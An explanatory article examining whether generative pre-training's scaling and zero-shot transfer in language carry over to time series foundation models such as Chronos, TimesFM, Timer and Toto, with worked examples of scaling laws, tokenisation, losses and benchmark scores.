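# Whether generative pre-training scales and transfers on time series as it does on language

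## What generative pre-training achieved in language, and what the same result would be for time series

Generative pre-training trains a neural network to predict a very large body of data piece by piece, before anyone has chosen a use for the network. In language, the method produced the GPT models and the chat systems that followed them. A time series is a sequence of measurements at regular intervals, such as the hourly load on an electricity grid, a shop's daily sales or a server's memory use every ten seconds. Since about 2024, several companies and universities have pre-trained similar networks on large collections of time series. They call these networks time series foundation models. *From Big Time Series Forecasting to Foundation Models for Structured Data* (Zhang, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) lists Chronos (from Amazon), TimesFM (Google), Moirai (Salesforce) and Toto (the monitoring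 company Datadog) among the main families.

Such a model takes the recent history of a series absent from its training data and returns a forecast without further fitting, whereas forecasters traditionally fitted a new model to each dataset. Researchers disagree about how much of the language result has carried over to time series, partly because they have different ideas of what that result was.

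### Next-token prediction and the decoder-only transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) trained models at OpenAI with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the start of a text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes a loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit of this loss), a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, and a probability of 1 gives zero. The program adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, and repeats this over billions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer for each prediction is the next token in the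 text.

The predicting network is nearly always a transformer. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which uses an operation called attention to mix information between positions. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. It scores each pair of positions by multiplying the query of one with the key of the other, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. These attention weights depend on the input text, even though the model's parameters stay fixed.

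A decoder-only model also uses a causal mask, which sets each position's scores for all later positions to minus infinity, making their weights zero (Chen and Wang, 2026, *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*). Position 10, for example, can use only positions 1 to 10. The mask makes training efficient because a single pass over a passage of 1,024 tokens yields a prediction to score at every position. To write new text, the program picks a token from the model's output, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

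### Zero-shot use

Surprisingly, a model trained on this objective could also do other language tasks. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. Researchers then tested it on tasks it had not been trained for, a setting they call zero-shot. On LAMBADA, where the task is to guess the last word of a passage, it got 63% right, against a previous record of 59%. It showed some ability in question answering, summarisation and translation, but specialised systems were still better.

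Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, repeated the exercise with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They compared three ways of posing a task without changing the weights: an instruction alone (zero-shot), an instruction with one worked example, and as many examples as would fit in the input, typically 10 to 100. On the trivia test TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% respectively. Across 42 benchmarks, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with model size, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognises something from its training data. The same question is open in forecasting, where the model receives no instruction, only the past values of the series.

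### The scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss followed a simple curve:

L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076

Here L is the average loss per token, in nats, on text held back from training, N is the number of parameters (leaving out the tables that turn tokens and positions into vectors), and Nc is a fitted constant of about 8.8 × 10^13. The formula holds when there is plenty of data and training runs long enough. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, a reduction of about 5%. The formula gives a loss of 2.38 nats for a model with one billion parameters and 2.25 for one with two billion, which means the typical probability of the correct token rises from about 9% to about 10.5%. Halving the loss would take a model roughly 9,000 times larger. The regularity impressed people because a lab could train small models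 and work out beforehand how well a big one would perform. Kaplan and colleagues found similar curves for the amount of data (exponent 0.095) and of computation (0.050).

They also tested the models on text unlike the training set, including books and Wikipedia. The loss on this text was higher than on familiar text by a roughly constant amount, so the two fell together. This is the closest the language work comes to a law of transfer, and it is much more specific than a finding that the models also work on other text.

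A pure power law goes to zero eventually, which cannot be right for text, because the words so far never fully fix the next one. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore fitted a formula with a floor to more than 400 training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N now counts all the parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The term A/N^α is the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss due to the limited number of training tokens. The fitted constants A, B, α and β are 406.4, 410.7, 0.34 and 0.28. E, with a fitted value of 1.69 nats, is the loss that an ideal predictor would still incur, so no increase in size or data removes it.

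These constants turned out to be less reliable than the general form of the formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart, refitted the formula and got a floor of 1.82. The original optimiser had stopped too early, and the rounding of the published constants made the fit worse still. The refit still supported the practical advice that, for a given budget of computation, model size and training data should grow at the same rate, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of the budget into size, partly because they used one learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their own advice with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat the 280-billion-parameter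 Gopher, which had used the same amount of computation. The ratio minimises only training loss for a fixed budget. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, developers now often train on far more tokens per parameter to get a small model that needs less computation to run.

The floor strongly affects how any scaling curve should be read. For a model with Chinchilla's size and data, the refitted formula gives a loss of about 1.97 nats, of which 1.82 is the floor. Doubling the parameters would lower the total loss by less than 1%. A nearly flat curve can therefore mean either that larger models have stopped learning or that little learnable error remains. In a noisy time series, the floor could be most of the error from the start.

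### What a forecast is and how to score it

"Using language models for time series" can mean two things. One is to take a trained language model, write the numbers out as text and ask for the continuation. This reuses weights learned from text, and test results may be contaminated because a popular test dataset may well have been on the web pages the model trained on. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection* (2025) addresses this by testing on artificial series and on stock prices from after the models' training. The other is to use the same training method on numbers, starting from fresh weights. The first version of Chronos followed language modelling closely, sorting scaled values into numbered bins and treating each bin as a token. Most later models instead take in patches, which are short runs of consecutive values. Whether generative pre-training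 carries over to time series is a question about this second approach, so a language model's success or failure at continuing digits does little to settle it.

A forecasting task has a context, which is the stretch of past values given to the model, and a horizon, which is the number of future steps to predict. The usual baseline is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. Take a café that counts its customers three times a day, with two days of context and a horizon of one day:

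| | Morning | Midday | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (context) | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Day 2 (context) | 12 | 34 | 22 |
| Day 3, seasonal naive forecast | 12 | 34 | 22 |
| Day 3, model's forecast | 14 | 36 | 23 |
| Day 3, what happened | 13 | 37 | 25 |

The model's forecasts miss by 1, 1 and 2 customers, an average of 1.33. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides this by the seasonal naive method's average error within the history. Predicting day 2 from day 1 would have missed by 2, 4 and 2, an average of 2.67, so the model's MASE is 0.50. Because of this scaling, scores can be averaged across series as different as cafés and power grids. On day 3, the seasonal naive forecast misses by 1, 3 and 3, for a MASE of 0.875. Benchmarks commonly then divide the model's MASE by the seasonal naive forecast's, which here gives 0.57, where any ratio below 1 means the model beat the baseline.

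Most current models output a range of possible values with probabilities, and the standard score for such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It equals the average distance between the forecast's possible values and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast. Suppose the forecast for the morning had been 12 or 14 with equal chances, and 13 customers came. Both average distances are 1, so the CRPS is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A single prediction of 14 would score 1, its absolute error. A forecast of 6 or 20 with equal chances is also centred on 13, but it scores 3.5 because its values are more spread out.

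*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) reports CRPS relative to the seasonal naive forecast. The advantage over that forecast varies by field. The largest Chronos model scored 0.53 on healthcare series and 0.79 on web and cloud series. The paper also reports each model's average rank across tasks. One unusual dataset has little effect on an average rank, but the rank doesn't show how large a gain is, because a model that is 0.1% better than the others on every task ranks first, as does one that is 20% better. A curve of average rank against model size is therefore not a scaling law in Kaplan's sense.

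Four benchmarks supply most of the recent evidence:

- GIFT-Eval is the usual general-purpose test, with 97 tasks from 23 datasets in seven fields and horizons from 6 to 900 steps. Aksu and colleagues published a separate pre-training collection that does not overlap with it.
- fev-bench has 100 tasks, and Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, included 46 with covariates, meaning extra series such as temperature that help to predict the target. GIFT-Eval scores every variable on its own, whereas *t0* (2026) counts 68 fev-bench tasks with covariates or several targets.
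- BOOM consists of server and software metrics from Datadog, which Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026), in *Toto 2.0*, use as their home ground.
- TIME has 98 tasks from 50 fresh datasets, which Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *It's TIME*, assembled so that no model would have trained on the test data.

### Three separate claims

"Time series models scale and transfer like language models" bundles together three claims that need different evidence.

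The scaling claim is that error falls predictably as models, data and computation grow. Testing it means training models of several sizes with a single recipe and checking whether the large models' errors match those extrapolated from the small ones. Success in language does not show that the claim holds for time series, as Edwards, Alvey and colleagues (2024) noted in *Scaling-laws for Large Time-series Models*. They then fitted their own scaling curves, but only for the error on the next step. As late as June 2026, Khwaja and colleagues wrote that the field had "*not* yet replicated" reliable scaling, and then reported it for their own models.

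The transfer claim is that a model forecasts well on datasets it never trained on. It does not depend on the scaling claim, because a small model can transfer well even if larger versions do no better. Scaling can also occur without transfer, if error falls smoothly on data from the training sources but does not fall on other data. The strength of a transfer result also depends on the baseline. The seasonal naive forecast is a much weaker baseline than a target-trained model, which is fitted to the dataset being forecast. In GIFT-Eval, target-trained models may learn from the first 90% of each dataset, and the test covers the last 10%.

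Another claim is that the scaling and the transfer come from the recipe, a decoder-only transformer trained on next-token prediction. This was easy to assume in language, because the models that scaled and the models that transferred were all of this type. Some time series models already complicate the claim. VisionTS starts from a model pre-trained on images and treats forecasting as filling in the missing part of a picture, yet in GIFT-Eval's first round it beat the seasonal naive forecast on CRPS in six of the seven fields. Toto 2.0 keeps the decoder-only network but learns to fill in whole masked stretches of a series at once instead of predicting one step at a time. Testing whether the recipe is responsible would require holding the data and the model size fixed and changing only the training objective or the attention mask.

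## What one token teaches in text and in a series

Text comes divided into words, and a language model's tokens follow that division fairly closely. A series of measurements has no such units, so anyone who trains a model on it must choose them. They must also choose how to score a prediction that is slightly off, which rarely comes up with words. Both choices affect how much the model can learn from each prediction.

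### From raw readings to a forecast

*A Decoder-Only Foundation Model for Time-Series Forecasting* (Das, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google's TimesFM processes a series such as a town's hourly electricity load over 512 hours, or about three weeks.

TimesFM first normalises each series to put them all on a common scale. It subtracts the mean of the first 32 readings from every value and divides by their standard deviation. If those readings average 40 megawatts with a standard deviation of 8, a later reading of 52 becomes 1.5. Data from a single house and a whole country then enter the network in roughly the same range. Using only the opening readings matters because a mean over all 512 hours would depend on later values, which forecasts from the early positions are not supposed to use.

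TimesFM then cuts the 512 values into 16 patches of 32. A small network with one hidden layer turns each patch into a vector, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position in the sequence. From here it works like a language model. The vectors pass through a stack of transformer layers with a causal mask, and another small network, the output head, converts each output vector into a forecast.

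The forecast from each position covers the next 128 hours, four times the length of an input patch. TimesFM runs twice to forecast 256 hours, adding its first 128 predictions to the input before the second run. It would need eight runs with 32-hour output patches, and errors in early predictions would have more chances to affect later ones. A final step reverses the normalisation to convert the predictions back to megawatts.

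Other models vary the details. *Timer* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses patches of 96 steps, embeds each with a single matrix and predicts the next 96 steps. It normalises each series with statistics from the series' whole training portion, splits datasets with several variables into single series, and draws training windows from one large pool, so a batch mixes datasets and periods. Toto 2.0 has to handle server metrics such as request rates, which can go from tens to millions per second. After a first scaling, Khwaja and colleagues therefore apply log(z + √(z² + 1)), which leaves small values almost unchanged and compresses large ones, so that 1,000 becomes 7.6.

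### Readings as a vocabulary

*Chronos* (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024) changes the data instead of the model. It divides each value by the average absolute value of the context, sorts the results into equally wide bins between −15 and 15, and trains an existing language architecture, T5, on the bin numbers. Of the 4,096 vocabulary entries, 4,094 are bins and two are special tokens, one for padding or missing values and one for the end of a sequence.

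The six café counts in the earlier example average 21.3 customers, so the count of 34 scales to 1.59. This falls into bin 2,265, whose centre converts back to 34.01 customers. Chronos then forecasts the way a language model generates text, by sampling one bin at a time from its predicted probabilities. Repeating this many times produces a set of possible futures, and their spread is the forecast distribution.

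Binning loses some precision. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) gives the distance between neighbouring bins as 30s/(B − 1), where s is the average absolute value of the context and B is the number of bins, and points out that a larger s therefore makes the forecast coarser. With 4,094 bins, the distance is about 0.7% of s. For the café that is a sixth of a customer, which is harmless. For air pressure, which stays near 1,013 hectopascals, it is 7.4 hectopascals, so an ordinary day's changes can fall within one or two bins. Chronos also cannot forecast a value above 15 times the context's average, which rules out some series with a strong trend. Most stock returns are close to zero and a few are extreme, and *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) places the largest rounding errors among the extremes, which share a few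 bins at the edge.

Patches of real values avoid this rounding, but they have no vocabulary. If each of 32 readings could fall into any of 4,094 bins, there would be about 10^115 possible patches, too many for any model to list a probability for each. A patch model therefore needs a different kind of output and a different loss. *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (2025) also lists hybrids, with tokens built from wavelets (short waves of different widths), learned codebooks of typical shapes, and byte-pair encoding, which builds many language models' vocabularies by merging frequent pairs.

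The number of training tokens also depends on how many observations each token holds. Chronos's training collection has about 84 billion observations, which would be 84 billion tokens at one observation each, or 2.6 billion in patches of 32. The larger Toto 2.0 models trained on 5.04 trillion observations, or about 157 billion patches. These figures are hard to compare with the 1.4 trillion text tokens used to train Chinchilla without knowing how much there was to learn from each token.

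### How many forecasts one window supplies

Khwaja and colleagues train on windows of 4,096 steps. In patches of 32, that gives 128 tokens. If the model's task is to predict the next patch, position 1 forecasts from 32 readings, position 2 from 64 and position 127 from 4,064. One pass over the window thus yields 127 forecasts to score, each with a different context length. A model that compresses the whole window into one vector and makes one forecast from it gets a single target from the same pass. (Toto 2.0, which fills in masked stretches instead, also averages its loss over all positions.)

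This is the dense supervision that makes language models efficient to train, and training on patches preserves it. Liu and colleagues credit Timer's ability to accept contexts of different lengths to the fact that each position is "independently supervised". In TimesFM, the output patches overlap, so the same reading can be a target at several positions. Hour 200 of the electricity series, for example, is a target for the positions that end at hours 96, 128, 160 and 192, so the model is trained to forecast it from four distances.

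Training only on whole patches would cover only context lengths that are multiples of 32 readings. Das and colleagues therefore hide a random number of readings, from 0 to 31, at the start of each training series. If they hide four, the model forecasts from 28 readings at position 1 and from 60 at position 2. Over many windows, training covers every context length from 1 to 512.

Chronos closely resembles a language model, but it uses a smaller share of its tokens as training targets. Its main versions encode 512 readings as context and are scored only on the next 64 readings and the end marker.

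The 127 forecasts from a window are also not independent training examples, because they come from one machine or one town over one stretch of time. A single unusual event affects many of them. The sentences of a single document are not independent either, but a text corpus changes subject far more often than a server's behavior changes.

### Four ways to score a near miss

The output head and the loss together determine whether a model forecasts a mean, a set of quantiles, a full distribution or sampled futures, as Chen and Wang stress in their review. Most time series models use one of four losses. In the table, y is the observed value.

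| Loss | Formula for one value | What the model outputs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p(bin containing y) | a probability for every bin | Chronos |
| Squared error | (y − ŷ)² | one number, ŷ | Timer, TimesFM |
| Negative log-likelihood | −log f(y; θ) | the parameters θ of a distribution with density f | Toto 1.0 |
| Pinball loss | τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q | a quantile q for each chosen level τ | Toto 2.0 |

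Cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, ignores the distance between bins. If a model gives the correct bin a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30 whether the other 0.9 sits in the neighbouring bin or at the far end of the scale. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the model to learn from the data which bins are close together. The benefit of their approach is that the forecast distribution can take any shape, including one with two separate peaks.

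Under squared error, an error of 10 adds a hundred times as much to the loss as an error of 1, and the forecast with the lowest expected loss is the mean of the possible outcomes. This forecast does not indicate how uncertain the model is.

A likelihood loss also trains the model to estimate the noise. If f is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the loss is ½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²). The second term divides the squared error by the model's estimate of the noise, so a larger σ reduces the effect of a miss, but it also increases the first term. The weakness of this loss is easiest to see in a constant series, where the model can lower its loss without limit by shrinking σ towards zero. Toto 1.0 used a mixture of Student-t distributions, which allow for more extreme values than the normal distribution. As Khwaja and colleagues built larger models, the loss based on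 this mixture became numerically unstable and diverged when predictions came close to zero, so they replaced it.

Their replacement, pinball loss, weights errors above and below a predicted quantile according to the quantile's level. If a model puts the 0.9 quantile at 100, it predicts that 90% of outcomes will fall below 100. An outcome of 110 then gives a loss of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and an outcome of 90 gives a loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1. Because errors are weighted nine times as heavily when the outcome is above the forecast, the expected loss is lowest when exactly one outcome in ten lies above it. Toto 2.0 predicts nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9, and averages their losses. Pinball loss equals CRPS when averaged over all quantile levels and doubled, so the training target is close to what the benchmarks measure.

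Training, however, uses the loss only through its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the forecast moves. For pinball loss, the gradient is −τ when the outcome lies above the forecast and 1 − τ when it lies below. With a forecast of 100 and τ at 0.9, the gradient is −0.9 whether the outcome is 101 or 200. Under squared error, the gradients would be −2 and −200. The gradient of pinball loss therefore gives the direction of an error but not its size. This protects training from extreme readings, but the optimiser, which uses gradients to update the weights, must set the size of each step from its running records of past gradients. Khwaja and colleagues suggest that this is why AdamW, the standard optimiser, suited their model less well than NorMuon, which rescales the updates neuron by neuron.

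### Where a series differs from a text

Das and colleagues note that time series have "no well defined vocabulary or grammar". The word "divorce" means much the same in a novel and in a court record, so what a model learns from one helps with the other. Bin 2,265, by contrast, means "1.59 times the recent average", a level that a café might reach during a busy lunch but a patient's temperature in Celsius could not. Only patterns can carry over from one series to another, such as a daily cycle, a slow rise or a return to normal after a spike, and researchers disagree about whether different fields share enough of them.

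Normalisation is necessary, but it makes this worse by removing information that a human forecaster would use. A battery cannot charge beyond 100%, but after scaling, that limit has a different value in each series. Normalisation can also shift zero, which often has a definite meaning, such as no sales or no sunlight. Ansari and colleagues chose to divide by the average without subtracting it so that zero stays at zero. Chronos also does not use dates or sampling intervals, so it has to infer a weekly cycle from the values alone.

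The sampling interval changes the content of a token more than anything in text does. A patch of 32 readings covers just over five minutes at ten-second intervals, 32 hours at hourly intervals, and two years and eight months at monthly intervals. A window of 4,096 ten-second readings lasts about eleven hours, so it never contains a full day. TimesFM trains on monthly series with at most 64 readings of context, which is two patches. Choosing the mix of intervals therefore means choosing what the model will learn. For Toto 2.0, Khwaja and colleagues cut the share of ten-second data in their server metrics from 78.5% to 47.1% and raised the share with intervals of five minutes or more from 5% to 35%.

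Neighbouring readings also carry much of the same information. The load on a grid at 3:01 is nearly the same as at 3:00, so a model that predicts one reading at a time can get a low error by copying the last one. Patches help because the model has to continue the series for 32 steps instead of one, but a simple rule still captures most of what can be predicted, and much of what it misses is noise.

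### How little a perfect model can gain

A small example shows how severe this can be. Let a series follow the rule

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + noise

where the noise is normally distributed and independent from step to step, and the series has mean 0 and variance 1. This is the one-variable case of the vector autoregression from which Chen and Wang start their review. Because the variance stays at 1, the noise must supply whatever the first term does not: 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. No forecaster can know the noise in advance, so the best possible squared error is 0.19, and the forecast that achieves it is 0.9 x(t).

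A forecaster who repeats the last value makes an error of x(t+1) − x(t) = −0.1 x(t) + noise, and the average square of that error is 0.01 + 0.19 = 0.20. A perfect model's mean squared error is 0.19, which is 5% lower. Its mean absolute error, the measure used in MASE, is only 2.5% lower.

At h steps ahead, the best possible error is 1 − 0.9^(2h), and repeating the last value gives an error of 2(1 − 0.9^h). Always predicting the long-run mean of zero gives an error of 1 at every horizon.

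| Steps ahead | Best possible | Repeat the last value | Always predict the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.190 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.651 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| 20 | 0.985 | 1.757 | 1.000 |

At 20 steps, the perfect model is 44% better than predicting the last value and 1.5% better than predicting the mean. Either comparison alone would give a wrong impression of how good the model is. A small or large gain over a baseline may therefore reflect the data rather than the model.

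In the same example, the perfect model's squared error one step ahead is 0.01 lower on average than the crudest rule's, but the difference varies from forecast to forecast with a standard deviation of about 0.09. It would take roughly 300 forecasts from unrelated points for the average advantage to exceed twice its standard error. Measured in nats, as language loss is, the advantage is 0.026 per reading, provided that both forecasters state their uncertainty correctly. Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives an improvement of about 0.12 nats per token when a language model grows from one billion parameters to two billion. On this series, then, replacing the crudest rule with a perfect model reduces the loss by about a fifth as much as that one doubling does in language.

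Real series usually have cycles, calendar effects and links to other series that this one lacks, and a good model can gain far more from those. But the example shows why two models of very different quality can score almost the same on a noisy dataset, and why averages over many datasets can hide where the gains come from.

### Choices that help one series and hurt another

Like noise, a model's design can cause errors that extra data cannot remove. Amazon's Chronos-Bolt, the successor to Chronos, reads patches of 16 values instead of single bins, embeds them with a continuous function and trains on pinball loss. It did well on the standard benchmarks, but Yuanzhao Zhang and William Gilpin found that the older Chronos was more accurate on chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow large over time.

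In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the reversal. The two models are easy to compare because they share the T5 architecture and have similar sizes and training data. The researchers also trained a Chronos-Bolt with patches of one value, to separate the effect of the patches from that of the embedding.

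Yu and colleagues tested patch size on the sum of a slow wave and another about 15 times faster. With patches of 16 values, the model followed the slow wave but lost the fast one. With single-value patches, it captured both. They prove that, under random initial weights, patches from different frequency ranges are embedded in nearly perpendicular directions, and they found that attention in the trained model strongly favoured the slow directions. Speed alone did not cause the failure, because the same model forecast the fast wave well when they adjusted it so that exactly 16 of its cycles fitted into one slow cycle. When they replaced the fast wave with random noise, large patches helped because the model smoothed the noise away.

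Patches can also obscure a cycle that does not fit them. In the town's electricity load, each 32-hour patch starts at a different time of day from the one before, and the starting hour repeats only every third patch. Timer's 96-hour patches always start at the same hour. To measure the effect, Yu and colleagues took the last 64 values of more than 10,000 real and synthetic series from Chronos's training data and searched the earlier values of each series for the most similar stretch that began at a patch boundary. The best match got worse as the patches got larger.

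A continuous embedding function gives similar numbers similar vectors. Chronos instead starts with a random vector for each bin and only partly learns that bin 2,265 lies next to bin 2,266. Surprisingly, this makes Chronos better at fine detail, because small differences stand out more. Yu and colleagues took 15 real datasets and shrank part of each context, so that a small pattern sat beside a large one. The more they shrank it, the worse Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Moirai became at continuing the small pattern, while Chronos was less affected.

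Chronos also concentrates its attention on the closest match in the context and copies what came next. On a plain repeating wave, this gave a nearly exact forecast. On a wave that swelled and then faded, Chronos matched the faint end to the faint beginning and predicted another swell, whereas Chronos-Bolt correctly continued the decline. With the swelling part removed, Chronos also predicted the decline correctly.

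The experiment on the loss used series of zeros and ones. When the series switched every five steps, Chronos, Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM made similar forecasts. When each value was random with equal chances, TimesFM moved towards the mean of 0.5, a value that never occurs. Chronos-Bolt also forecast values between 0 and 1, since any number in that range is a median of such a series. Chronos predicted zeros and ones. The contrast depends partly on which output is compared, because a model trained with pinball loss can place its lower quantiles at 0 and its upper ones at 1. Separate quantiles cannot express whether a one tends to follow another one, which requires a model that produces whole paths, as Chronos does.

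All three choices affected the results when Yu and colleagues added outliers to a smooth wave. Chronos did better when the outliers were small and few. Chronos-Bolt got worse as the outliers grew larger, because its embedding turns large values into large vectors that outweigh the rest of the context. As the number of outliers rose, patches of 16 began to outperform patches of one. Chronos was good on average but erratic, because it sometimes predicted an outlier of its own.

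Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2026) tie these results to scaling laws in slides for the same work at the machine learning conference ICLR. They include a floor in their formula for the loss, as Hoffmann and colleagues did for text, and argue that for time series this floor "cannot be neglected". It contains noise, as in the autoregressive example, and the extra loss from what they call "irreconcilable goals", where a setting that suits one dataset worsens results on another.

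Their evidence that these biases exist is stronger than their evidence that the biases are permanent. Many of the test series are artificial, each built to bring out one bias, and most of the comparisons involve only two models. Toto 2.0 turns a patch of 32 numbers into a vector with at least 256 entries, which has ample room for every detail, so large patches make fast patterns harder to learn but not impossible. Model size also has an effect. When Yu and colleagues tested Chronos models on a simple and a more complicated continuation of the same context, the large version favored the simple one more consistently than the smaller versions did.

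Conflicting training targets are harder to overcome. A spike in a smooth demand curve may be a recording error in one dataset and the start of a weekly promotion in another. If the two contexts look the same after normalisation, more training data cannot help the model tell them apart, and its best forecast is a compromise weighted by how often each case occurred in training. Extra information, such as a longer history or a record of planned promotions, could distinguish them.

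## The case that the language recipe carries over

The researchers who built the first large forecasting models knew about most of these differences and used language models as their template anyway. Liu and colleagues, the Tsinghua University group behind Timer, call the success of generative pre-training in language a "blueprint" for time series. In slides about Timer, they say a large time series model should work in many fields, handle several kinds of task, get better with scale and eventually learn from examples in its input.

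### Why the recipe might work

People who hold this view argue that time series from unrelated fields share basic shapes. Charts of a river's flow and a shop's sales both contain cycles, slow trends, sudden jumps and disturbances that fade. If most series combine a small number of such shapes, a model that has seen each shape often enough should recognise it in a new field.

Das and colleagues used this idea in TimesFM. They generated 3 million artificial series of 2,048 readings each by adding together trends made of straight segments, waves of random period, steps, and processes in which a random shock dies away over the following readings. One training sample in five came from this set. When they trained a second model without the artificial series, its hourly forecasts for electricity transformers were almost unchanged, but its forecasts at 15-minute intervals were clearly worse. The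 real training data contains many hourly series, in which a day lasts 24 steps, but few 15-minute series, in which a day lasts 96. The model therefore seems to have learned the longer cycle partly from the artificial waves. This is fairly direct evidence that shapes learned from artificial series carry over to real ones, though it comes from only four test datasets.

Proponents also argue that one causal model can serve people with very different amounts of historical data. Many earlier neural forecasters accepted a single input length and produced a single output length, so changing either meant training a new model. Timer accepts any number of patches up to 15. When Liu and colleagues lengthened its context on traffic data from three patches (288 readings) to seven (672), its error fell without any change to the weights.

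Dense supervision should let a causal model learn more from the same data than a model that makes one forecast per window. Das and colleagues compared TimesFM with PatchTST, a transformer that reads the whole context and makes a single forecast. They gave both models 200 million parameters, the same data and the same amount of computation. On the Monash archive, a public collection with many short series, PatchTST's error was 1.06 times that of repeating the last value, and TimesFM's was 0.68 times. On the electrical transformer readings, where both models had a full context of 512 steps, their errors were nearly equal, at 0.35 and 0.36.

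Das and colleagues attribute the gap on Monash to training: PatchTST rarely trained on short windows, because most were 512 time steps long, and it completed fewer training steps for the same computation. The experiment therefore supports causal training as a computationally efficient way to cover every context length, but it is weaker evidence that causal training extracts more from each window.

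### Timer and the value of a head start

Timer is small compared with language models. Liu and colleagues trained versions with 1 million to 67 million parameters on about 1 billion observations from 29 datasets in seven fields, including energy, health and transport. Training minimized the squared error in predicting the next patch of 96 readings. In their main test, they fine-tuned the pre-trained model on a small share of a new dataset's training data and compared it with an identical network that started from random weights. They also trained two strong small models on all of each dataset's training data and kept the better score for comparison.

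The table gives the mean squared error, on normalised data, for forecasts 96 steps ahead.

| Dataset | 1% of data, random start | 1% of data, pre-trained | All data, random start | All data, pre-trained | Best small model, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer readings (ETTh1) | 0.428 | 0.366 | 0.363 | 0.358 | 0.370 |
| Electricity use (ECL) | 0.215 | 0.140 | 0.132 | 0.136 | 0.129 |
| Road occupancy (Traffic) | 0.545 | 0.390 | 0.352 | 0.351 | 0.360 |
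| Weather | 0.246 | 0.166 | 0.165 | 0.154 | 0.149 |
| California traffic (PEMS04) | 0.320 | 0.172 | 0.125 | 0.107 | 0.115 |

With 1% of the data, pre-training cut the error by 14% to 46%. With all the data, the effect ranged from a 14% cut to a slight increase. On electricity use and weather, the pre-trained Timer never matched the best small model, whatever share of the data it used. Pre-training therefore mostly made up for missing data, which makes it much more valuable to a new shop with three months of sales than to a grid operator with ten years of records.

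Because the two networks differ only in their starting weights, comparing them isolates the effect of pre-training. Liu and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit carries over from one field to another. They pre-trained one model only on energy series and another only on series from nature, then adapted both to weather data using 5% of its training set. The error was 0.229 with no pre-training, 0.171 after energy series and 0.162 after nature series, so pre-training on the unrelated field gave most of the benefit. It gave much less of the benefit on electricity use, where the error was 0.179 with no pre-training, 0.165 after nature series and 0.141 after energy series. With the full training set, both kinds of pre-training made the electricity forecasts very slightly worse.

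The group also tried Timer on other tasks, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. One was to find the anomaly in each of 250 series. Timer forecast every stretch of a series and flagged those where its forecast was far off. The anomaly was among the worst-forecast 10% of stretches in 172 series, compared with 146 for the same network without pre-training.

### What Timer showed about size and data

Liu and colleagues studied the effect of model size by pre-training models of several widths on the same data, adapting each to four California traffic datasets and averaging the errors.

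| Parameters | Error after adapting on 5% of the data | Error after adapting on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 0.203 | 0.159 |
| 13 million | 0.177 | 0.140 |
| 29 million | 0.161 | 0.132 |
| 50 million | 0.152 | 0.130 |

In the middle column, each doubling of model size lowers the error by about 7%, which is close to the steady curve that Kaplan and colleagues found for text. In the right-hand column, the gain per doubling shrinks from about 6% to under 2%. If the 7% rate continued, a Timer with one billion parameters would reach an error of about 0.11 after adapting on 5% of the data. The lowest error any Timer reached in these scaling tests with four times as much data was 0.123, so the gains would probably shrink well before that size, but four points from one kind of data aren't enough to tell where.

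More pre-training data helped less than more parameters did. Moving from the smallest version of the collection to the full one, about twelve times larger, lowered the largest model's error from 0.149 to 0.138 with 5% of the target data, and from 0.129 to 0.123 with 20%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models were already near the best possible score on these datasets. The larger versions of the collection also contain a greater share of hard series by design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of quantity.

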